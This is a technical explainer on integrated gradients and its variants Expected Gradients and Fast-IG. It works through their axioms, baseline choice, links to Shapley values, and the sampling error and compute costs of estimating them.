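# Expected Gradients and Fast Integrated Gradients: how they work and where they fall short of plain integrated gradients

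## Integrated gradients, its baseline and its cost

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, an attribution, which is a number for how much that feature contributed to one output of the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to image classifiers, text models and a chemistry model. IG can help with debugging. For example, it revealed that the name "charles" pushed a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need towards the "yes or no" category. Expected Gradients and Fast-IG are later variants that each change one part of IG's formula.

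### Why the gradient alone is not enough

In a linear model, the obvious attribution for a feature is its coefficient times its value. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, can take their place. The Input×Gradient method multiplies each feature's value by its gradient at the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network of one variable:

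f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the input is x = 2 and the point of comparison is x = 0, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only x changed, so the whole increase should be attributed to x. But f is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is zero and Input×Gradient gives 2 × 0 = 0.

This is usually called saturation. The model's output is flat around the input, so the gradient is near zero even though the feature matters. Saturation also happens in real networks. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, as an image faded in from a baseline. The score for the correct class rose sharply early on and then barely changed, so the gradient at the finished image held little information about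 what had raised the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still cite saturation to explain why raw gradients can miss a feature that changes the prediction substantially.

### The formula

IG gets around the flat region by collecting gradients all the way from a reference input to the input that needs explaining. The reference input is the baseline. For feature i,

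IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model output being explained (for a classifier, usually the score of one class), x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input.

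In the example, x′ = 0 and x = 2, so the point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, so the attribution is (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). If g(α) is the output at the point α along the line, then by the chain rule the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the partial derivative for feature i. Integrating each feature's term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions add up to the integral of the whole slope, which is g(1) − g(0), or f(x) − f(x′).

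### What the axioms require, and whether they single out IG

It is hard to test an attribution method by experiment. One can delete the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the score drops, but the mutilated image may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, so they argued from axioms:

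- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b), also known as dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets an attribution of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however different their insides.
- Completeness: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).
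- Linearity: the attributions for a·f₁ + b·f₂ are a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

IG satisfies all six. The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a), as the ReLU example shows. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid that failure by passing finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. But the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so these methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

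The 2017 paper also argued that IG was the only path method to meet the requirements, but both steps of the argument were later shown to fail. (A path method, or path attribution, integrates gradients along any path from baseline to input, straight or not.) The first step relied on a theorem from economics about sharing costs, according to which only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises, whereas a neural network's output can fall as its inputs rise. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem therefore does not carry over. A path that doubles back meets the same four axioms, yet its attributions are not an average over the one-directional paths that the theorem allows. The second step claimed that symmetry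 preservation then singles out the straight line, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found other paths that preserve symmetry. These paths are straight whenever two features have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, which is the only case the axiom covers, and bend otherwise. Lerma and Lucas considered their counterexample artificial and saw no reason in it to give up straight lines.

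Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the claim by adding axioms. They prove that IG is the only method in each of these cases:

- Among path methods whose path never doubles back, IG alone preserves symmetry and also gives the same attributions when a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius (affine scale invariance).
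- Among attribution methods in general, IG alone combines linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance with two further rules. No feature gets negative credit if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input, and credit is proportional to the features' values if the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero.
- IG alone combines completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) with symmetric monotonicity, which says roughly that a steeper gradient throughout must earn at least as much credit per unit of change.
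- For smooth (analytic) functions, IG alone divides the credit for a product of powers according to the exponents and extends that rule continuously to other functions. With a baseline of zero, the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ gives 100/101 of the credit to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂.

How much this matters depends on how compelling one finds the extra axioms. The Shapley value, an alternative rule from game theory, splits the credit for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ equally. The two rules also differ on min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). IG gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller feature, while the Shapley value again gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring either answer was "somewhat subjective", and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists. Their theorems also take the baseline as given, so a user who accepts every axiom still has to choose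 a baseline.

### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the model's score is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. But an attacker can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly to make a baseline that scores zero for "elephant", and the attributions may then reflect the tampering. They therefore say the baseline should also carry no signal, like a black image for vision models or a vector of zeros for word embeddings. They concede that an image of random noise would qualify just as well as a black one, and their only argument for black is that it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

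A black baseline gives zero attribution to any input pixel that is already black, whatever the gradient, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. If a network recognises a blackbird by its black feathers, IG with this baseline gives the feathers no attribution, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, call this "baseline blindness" and show it on a photograph of a ski mask. Any other constant-colour baseline, such as white, has the same defect for pixels of its own colour.

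The problem also arises outside images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is zero and the user runs IG with an all-zero baseline, IG gives blood sugar no credit for the prediction of high risk, even though such a reading would be fatal.

IG gives no credit to a feature whose value equals the baseline. This is defensible only if the baseline value means the feature is absent. With a black baseline, IG gives no credit to the black pixels in a blackbird's feathers, even though the feathers are present.

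The choice of baseline also affects features that differ from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ changes along the path. The output rises from 0 to 1 in both cases, and both attributions are correct relative to their baselines.

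On real images, the choice of baseline changes IG's scores enough to matter for benchmarks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet images by adding and removing pixels in order of their attributed importance and tracking the model's output, with higher scores being better. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score, from 0.156 with an all-zero image to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. A baseline of the mean colour scored 0.272.

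### The number of gradients

For a real network the integral rarely has a formula that one can write down, so software replaces it with a sum over m points on the line:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each point needs one gradient evaluation (one forward and one backward pass through the model). A single evaluation gives the partial derivatives for all features at once, so IG takes about m times as much computation as a plain gradient, however many pixels the image has. Software can process the points in batches, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

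In the ReLU example with m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, against a true value of 1. The estimate is 0.96 with m = 25 and 0.99 with m = 101. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, and the estimate is zero. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) derive that, for a weighted version of the integral on smooth models, the error of a regular sum also shrinks in proportion to 1/m, whereas the error of random sampling shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m.

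In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 evaluations usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though their highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′), and increasing m if the two are far apart. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral. A large gap therefore means that m is too small, but individual attributions can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because their errors can cancel in the total.

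Recent work suggests that the right m depends heavily on the model. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides the output among 16,384 pathways inside a network, used a black baseline and 1,012 images of one class. With 8 steps, the smallest number tested, the gap was already below 1% of the change in output. At 64 steps, the errors of individual pathways, measured separately so that they could not cancel out in the total, were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

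Language models need far more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluation points, excluding trial runs and checks. The default in Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, an implementation for PyTorch, is 50 points. Captum spaces them by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which is more efficient than even spacing on smooth functions, but 50 points may still be too few for a language model, so the optional convergence check is worth switching on.

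Expected Gradients averages IG over many baselines drawn from a distribution, usually the training data, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary baseline. Fast-IG reduces computation by replacing the integral with a single gradient.

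## Expected Gradients: averaging over many baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed Expected Gradients (EG) in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* to avoid choosing a baseline arbitrarily. They also needed a method that required little enough computation to use during training.

### The derivation

Write IGᵢ(x, x′) for the IG attribution of feature i when the baseline is x′. Now let the baseline be random. It comes from a distribution D with density p_D, usually the distribution of the training data. EG is the average of IG over this distribution:

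EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) · p_D(x′) dx′

If D is a finite training set, the outer integral is just the mean of IG over all the training examples, each with the same weight. (*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) objects to the equal weights, on the grounds that some baselines are more relevant to a given input than others.)

IG is itself an integral, so writing it out puts one integral inside another:

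EGᵢ(x) = ∫ [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα ] · p_D(x′) dx′

Erion and colleagues merge the two. The integral of a function from 0 to 1 is the function's average value when α is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) doesn't depend on α, so it can move inside that average. This leaves a single expectation over two random quantities, the baseline and the position on the line:

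EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ], with x′ ∼ D and α ∼ U(0, 1)

Expected Gradients (EG) picks a random baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the feature's change from baseline to input. The feature's EG attribution is the average of this product over all possible picks.

The last two formulas define the same number but are computed differently. With 50,000 training examples and 50 points on each line, the nested version needs 2.5 million gradient evaluations to explain one prediction. A modest number of random pairs (x′, α) is enough to estimate the single expectation, with some sampling error.

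### What it means not to know a feature

A neural network can't run with an input missing, so to measure what a feature contributes, an attribution method has to replace its value with another. IG uses the baseline's value. If the baseline is all zeros, a medical model treats an unknown blood sugar as a reading of zero. EG averages over baselines drawn from the training data, so it replaces an unknown blood sugar with readings from that data, each used as often as it occurs there.

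EG with training images as baselines explains why an image scores higher or lower than the training images do on average, whereas IG with a black baseline explains why it scores higher than a black image.

A black baseline gives black pixels no attribution, and EG largely fixes this. For a black pixel, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero only for baselines that are also black in that place, so a blackbird's feathers can now receive attribution. A single random image would not be enough, because some of its pixels would match the input by chance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that averaging over many draws solves this problem.

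EG represents not knowing a feature by drawing each baseline independently of the input. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and a patient is two metres tall. Someone who knew only the height would guess a high weight, but EG draws its baseline weights from patients of all heights. One version of SHAP values, discussed below, does take the known features into account.

The user still has to choose D. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether EG has only postponed the problem of choosing a baseline. It defends using the training data by arguing that supervised learning already assumes that training and test data share one distribution. A later section covers objections to this choice. Other choices are possible. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics that averaged over background events (those without the signal of interest) and found the attributions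 more meaningful than those from a zero baseline.

A single baseline is sometimes better than an average over many. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of someone refused a loan. A baseline with the applicant's age gives age an attribution of zero, so the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. They suggest random baselines when no single baseline stands out.

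### An example with two baselines

Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0) or (2, 2) with equal probability. The gradient of f is (x₂, x₁).

The points on the line from (0, 0) are (α, α). The gradient for x₁ is α, which averages 1/2 over the line. Since x₁ rises by 1, its attribution is 1/2. The two features play the same role, so x₂ also gets 1/2. The total of 1 matches the rise in output from 0 to 1.

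From (2, 2), the points are (2 − α, 2 − α). The gradients for x₁ and x₂ are both 2 − α, which averages 3/2. Both features fall by 1, so each has an attribution of −3/2. The total of −3 matches the fall in output from 4 to 1.

| Baseline | Output there | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −3/2 | −3/2 | −3 |
| Average (EG) | 2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

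EG therefore gives −1/2 to each feature. The output is 1 at the input and averages 2 over the baselines, and EG splits the difference of −1 equally between the two features.

The single-expectation formula gives the same answer. If the sampled baseline is (0, 0), the quantity inside the expectation for x₁ is α, which lies between 0 and 1. If the sampled baseline is (2, 2), the quantity is −(2 − α), which lies between −2 and −1. The average over all draws is −1/2, although no single draw gives that value.

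Averaging the baselines first and running IG once takes less computation than EG, but on a nonlinear model it generally gives different attributions. Here the mean baseline is (1, 1), which is the input itself, so IG gives (0, 0). The model's output at the mean baseline is 1, but its average output over the baselines is 2. IG from the mean baseline accounts for the difference from 1, whereas EG accounts for the difference from 2. On a linear model the two methods agree, because both give each feature its coefficient times its distance from the mean.

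EG also depends on how the features vary together. Suppose we shuffle the values of x₂ among the baselines, so that (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2) are equally likely. Each feature on its own keeps the same distribution, but the average output falls from 2 to 1, and EG changes from (−1/2, −1/2) to (0, 0). The baselines should therefore be whole training examples, because drawing each feature separately gives attributions for a different distribution.

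### Completeness and the other axioms

For any one baseline, the IG attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). EG averages the attributions over baselines, and it makes no difference whether one adds up the features before or after averaging. The total is therefore

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)], with x′ ∼ D

So completeness now means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines. If a classifier gives an image a score of 0.9 for "goldfinch" and its average score over the baselines is 0.1, the attributions add up to 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to look for a baseline with a score near zero has no direct counterpart here, because D determines the average output.

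Erion and colleagues list five axioms that EG satisfies, and Lundstrom and colleagues later worked out the proofs and conditions. Three axioms carry over unchanged from IG. Implementation invariance holds because two networks that compute the same function have the same IG attributions for every baseline, and therefore the same average. Sensitivity (b) holds because a feature that the model ignores gets zero for every baseline, so its average is zero. Linearity holds because the attributions for a·f₁ + b·f₂ combine linearly for every baseline, so their averages do too. Changing a feature's units also leaves the attributions unchanged, provided that the baselines change units along with the input.

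The remaining axioms mention the baseline's value, so Lundstrom and colleagues had to restate them for a distribution:

- Sensitivity (a): if the baselines differ from the input in one feature only, and their average output differs from f(x), that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input, they get equal attributions provided that swapping them also leaves D unchanged.
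- Non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls on the way from any of the baselines to the input, no feature gets a negative attribution.

The new version of sensitivity (a) still allows EG to give zero to a feature that changes the output. If f(x) = x, the input is x = 1, and the baselines 0 and 2 are equally likely, the feature gets 1 from the first baseline and −1 from the second, so EG gives it zero even though it changes the output in both cases. The axiom permits this because the average output over the baselines is 1, the same as f(x). A zero from EG can therefore mean that a feature has no effect, or that its effects relative to different baselines cancel out.

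Erion and colleagues argue that EG satisfies symmetry because a symmetric function of symmetric functions is itself symmetric, but they leave out the condition that D must also be symmetric in the two features. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), and suppose x₁ averages 0 in the training data while x₂ averages 1/2. EG gives 1 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂, although f is symmetric in them and their values are equal. This seems reasonable, since x₁ is further from its average, but on real data two features with the same role in the model will seldom get exactly the same attribution.

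All of this holds for the exact expectation. In an estimate from random draws, completeness holds only approximately, but a feature that the model ignores still gets an attribution of exactly zero, because its gradient is zero at every point.

### Aumann–Shapley values

The Shapley method changes features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and measures how much each change alters the output. A feature's attribution is the average of its effect over all possible orders. IG moves all the features together in a straight line, so it isn't obvious that the two methods are related.

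The Aumann-Shapley rule links the Shapley value to IG. It applies to games with so many players that each one alone is negligible. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how to get to this rule from the Shapley value by cutting each feature's change into m small steps, treating each step as a separate player, and computing the Shapley value for all of these players. A random order of the players mixes small steps from different features, so most orders trace a path close to the straight line from baseline to input. As m grows, the result approaches IG if the function is smooth.

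Their example f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³ shows the effect. At the input (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the total to divide between the two features is 216.

| Steps per feature | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley value) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| Limit (IG) | 180 | 36 |

In general, x₁ gets 180 − 10/m. As m grows, the split approaches 5 to 1, the ratio of the two features' values. Sundararajan and Najmi find this split "a bit more principled" than the Shapley one, though that depends on whether credit should be proportional in such cases.

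EG is therefore the average of Aumann–Shapley values over random baselines.

### When EG equals SHAP values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to a model's features. The name covers at least two quantities, which differ in how they fill in the features not yet included.

Random-baseline Shapley values fill in the features that are still off from a baseline drawn from D, regardless of the features already on. Conditional Shapley values fill them in from the training examples that match the input on the features already on. For the two-metre patient, the random-baseline version uses the weights of all patients, and the conditional version uses only the weights of patients who are two metres tall.

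EG is closer to the random-baseline version, since both average over the same baselines. They differ in the route from baseline to input. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved when the route makes no difference. For smooth functions, the Aumann–Shapley and Shapley rules agree for every baseline and every input if and only if the function is the sum of two parts:

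- a multilinear part, made up of products in which no feature has a power above 1, such as 3x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- an additive part, in which each term involves only one feature, such as x₁² + sin(x₂)

If the two rules agree for each baseline, their averages also agree, so EG equals the random-baseline Shapley values for functions of this form, for any input and any D. For example, x₁x₂ is multilinear, and its Shapley values in the two-baseline example are also (−1/2, −1/2). For any other smooth function, the two differ for some input and some D, but they can still agree in particular cases. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both rules must split the total equally because the features are interchangeable.

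Neural networks rarely have this form. Even a single ReLU can make IG and the Shapley value differ, as in the earlier example min(x₁, x₂), which equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

EG equals conditional Shapley values if the function has the form above and the features are independent under D. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that random-baseline and conditional Shapley values are equal when the features are independent, because the known features then give no information about the unknown ones. If either condition fails, EG and conditional Shapley values can differ.

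Suppose two features are both 0 in half of the training data and both 1 in the other half, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. At the input (1, 1), EG and the random-baseline Shapley value both give 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The conditional Shapley value gives 1/4 to each, because either feature's value determines the other's. Whichever feature is added first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, the second adds nothing, and each feature is first in half of the orderings.

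The same thing happens with real data. In 2019, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but the conditional Shapley values for those seven were not zero. In a discrimination audit, this could make it look as if a model used a feature that it ignores. EG always gives unused features zero attribution because their gradients are always zero. Conditional values do stay within realistic data, as Sarpong and Commey note in their 2026 survey, but they require estimating many conditional averages. EG and random-baseline Shapley values are better for finding which features the model uses, while conditional values are better for finding which features carry information about the prediction.

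Software documentation tends to blur these distinctions. The SHAP library's documentation describes EG as an adaptation of IG that approximates SHAP values, and labels the output "Estimated SHAP values". The *Expected Gradients* help page of the R package innsight gives GradSHAP as another name for the method and also describes its results as approximate Shapley values. But more random draws only bring the estimate closer to EG, so any difference between EG and the Shapley values for a given model remains.

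### How EG differs from SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is another method that averages gradients over random draws, and it is easy to confuse with EG. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to clean up gradient maps of images, which tend to look noisy. They suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times and average the gradients:

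SmoothGradᵢ(x) = E[ ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ ], with ε ∼ N(0, σ²)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" suggests a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Its formula has no baseline, no path and no factor for the feature's change, so the results don't add up to a difference in output. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the model is near the input, whereas EG divides the difference between the input's score and the average score among the features.

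SmoothGrad and EG give different results on the saturating function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the function is flat, and noise with σ = 0.1 almost never reaches the slope below x = 1, so SmoothGrad gives practically zero. If baselines 0 and 2 are equally likely, EG gives 1/2, the average of 1 for the first baseline and 0 for the second.

Smilkov and colleagues also combine SmoothGrad with IG by adding noise to the input and averaging the resulting IG maps. Their baseline stays fixed, whereas EG varies the baseline for a fixed input. Captum's GradientShap adds white noise to the input and draws random baselines, so it matches EG only if the noise is set to zero.

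The two methods look most alike if EG's baselines are themselves noisy copies of the input, x′ = x + ε. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares this case with a variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input. EG then becomes

EGᵢ(x) = E[ −εᵢ · ∂f(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ ]

The SmoothGrad variant multiplies by xᵢ + εᵢ, while EG multiplies by −εᵢ (the article leaves out the minus sign). The variant also takes every gradient at the noisy image, whereas EG takes gradients all along the line between the noisy image and the original.

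The multiplier makes a large difference. In a linear model with coefficients wᵢ, the gradient is wᵢ everywhere and the noise averages to zero. The SmoothGrad variant therefore gives wᵢxᵢ, the usual attribution for a linear model, while EG gives zero to every feature. EG's result is correct under completeness, because a linear model's average output over noisy copies of an input equals its output at the input itself, so there is nothing to attribute.

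## Estimating Expected Gradients: samples, error and cost

Software estimates EG from random draws, each of which takes one gradient evaluation, so the compute needed depends on how many draws a usable estimate requires.

### The sampling algorithm

Erion and colleagues turn the single expectation directly into a procedure:

1. Draw a baseline x′ at random from D and a position α at random between 0 and 1.
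2. Take the gradient of f at the point x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Multiply each feature's partial derivative by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
4. Repeat k times, with a new baseline and a new α each time, and average the results.

As a formula, with j counting the draws, the estimate is

EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) · ∂f(x′⁽ʲ⁾ + α⁽ʲ⁾(x − x′⁽ʲ⁾))/∂xᵢ

All features share the same k draws.

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) again, with the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2) equally likely. Four draws might come out like this:

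| Baseline | α | Point on the line | Partial derivative for x₁ | Change in x₁ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| (2, 2) | 0.8 | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| (2, 2) | 0.1 | (1.9, 1.9) | 1.9 | −1 | −1.9 |
| (0, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The average is −0.55, and the exact EG attribution is −0.5. Another four draws would give a different number, but the estimate is unbiased, so over many repetitions it averages out to the exact value, even with k = 1. The regular sum used for IG gives the same answer every time for a given m, but that answer is usually a little off. For the saturating function, five steps gave 0.8 instead of 1.

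### Gradient evaluations per prediction

| Method | Gradient evaluations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IG, one baseline, m steps | m | 50 steps: 50 |
| IG averaged over n baselines, m steps each | n·m | 100 baselines, 50 steps: 5,000 |
| EG, k draws | k | 200 draws: 200 |

None of these counts depends directly on the number of features, which is the main advantage of gradient methods over exact Shapley values. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026), which compares attribution methods for banks' forecasts of loan losses, states that computing exact Shapley values takes up to 2ᵈ model runs for d inputs. For 20 inputs, that is more than a million runs, whereas IG needs only m gradients.

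Some overviews still give the figure in the second row for EG. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) lists the computation for IG as proportional to the path length, and for EG as proportional to the path length times the number of baselines. This is because it describes EG as averaging IG attributions over several training examples used as baselines, which is the nested version of the definition. Implementing that version does take n·m gradient evaluations, but the formula printed beside the description is the single expectation, which takes only k.

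The two versions converge to the same attributions, so using n·m gradient evaluations is valid but unnecessary. However, the user chooses k, and a low k isn't worth the saved computation if the attributions are mostly noise.

### Where the error comes from

A single draw has error because it uses only one of many baselines and only one point on the line from that baseline to the input. These two sources of error are easy to separate in the example.

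As in the previous section, a draw for x₁ equals α if the baseline is (0, 0) and α − 2 if it is (2, 2). The averages, 1/2 and −3/2, each lie 1 away from the EG value of −1/2, so the choice of baseline contributes a variance of 1. Around either average, the draw varies only because α does, and a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The variance of one draw is therefore

1 + 1/12 = 13/12

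The draws are independent, so the average of k draws has variance 13/(12k), and its standard error (the typical size of the error) is √(13/(12k)).

| Draws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 100 draws, the standard error is about a fifth of the attribution. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, k, so each additional decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many draws.

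IG is far more accurate on the same function. From the baseline (0, 0), a 100-step sum takes the gradient at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. These values average 0.505, and the exact answer is 0.5, so the error is 0.005. EG would need about 43,000 draws to reduce its standard error to that level. Halving the error takes twice as many steps for IG but four times as many draws for EG.

Only a small part of this gap comes from sampling randomly instead of regularly along the line. If EG could compute the integral over α exactly, its standard error at 100 draws would fall from 0.104 to 0.100. The rest comes from variation between EG's baselines, since IG uses only one. IG's answer is precise, but it is the attribution relative to (0, 0), which is +1/2, not the −1/2 that EG estimates.

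How much of the error comes from α and how much from the baselines depends on the model. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so all the error comes from the baselines. In the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with baselines 0 and 2 equally likely, a draw is 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 3/4, of which α accounts for 1/2 and the baseline for 1/4. If a model is flat along most of the line and steep in a short stretch, α adds a lot of variance because few draws land in the steep stretch.

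Nobody can work out the variance by hand for a real model, but it can be estimated from the draws. The estimated standard error of a feature's attribution is the standard deviation of its k separate products divided by √k. Standard errors can differ greatly between features of the same input, so a total that looks stable is little evidence that any one feature's attribution is stable.

### A new baseline for every draw

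Suppose there is a budget of 100 gradient evaluations. One could use 100 baselines with one random point each, or 10 baselines with 10 random points each, or any other split. Write V_b for the variance of the IG attribution from one baseline to another, and V_α for the average variance of a draw around the IG attribution of its own baseline. With n baselines and m random points on each line, the variance of the estimate is

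V_b/n + V_α/(n·m)

The second term depends only on the total number of gradients, so it is the same for every split. The first term depends on the number of baselines alone. For a fixed budget it is smallest if every gradient gets its own baseline. In the example, V_b = 1 and V_α = 1/12:

| Baselines | Points on each line | Part from baselines | Part from α | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
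| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.0008 | 0.71 |

In the lower rows, spacing the points evenly instead of randomly can bring the α part of the error close to zero, but with 10 baselines the standard error is still 0.32. Someone who runs 50-step IG from a handful of random training images and averages the maps uses most of the computation to reduce the smaller source of error, at least on a model like this one.

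An exception is when D is small enough to use every baseline in it. The example has only two baselines. Running IG from both with 50 steps each also takes 100 gradients, and gives −0.49, an error of 0.01 instead of 0.10. V_b drops out because no baseline is sampled at random. The same applies if a user has deliberately chosen, say, five reference images and wants the average over exactly those five.

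### How many draws are enough

The measured figures for IG and EG are not directly comparable, though the literature sometimes treats them as if they were.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), who introduced Fast-IG in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, tested how many steps IG needs on AlexNet, an early image classifier, using the ImageNet validation images. They computed IG with step counts doubling from 1 to 256 and measured the mean absolute difference from IG with 300 steps. They judged that the attributions had converged at about 128 steps. The 300-step reference, which is the upper end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, is itself an approximation, so the difference must reach zero at 300 steps even if the sum has not converged to the integral. This is probably a minor worry for a network as simple as AlexNet. The more recent results in the first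 section vary widely between models, so the AlexNet figure of 128 is not a general rule.

Hesse and colleagues also state that EG converges after about 128 steps, but the experiment they cite measures only IG. The variance calculation gives no reason to expect the same number for EG. EG's error comes mostly from how much the attributions differ between baselines. IG's convergence curve doesn't measure that difference, because IG's error comes from a regular sum along one line.

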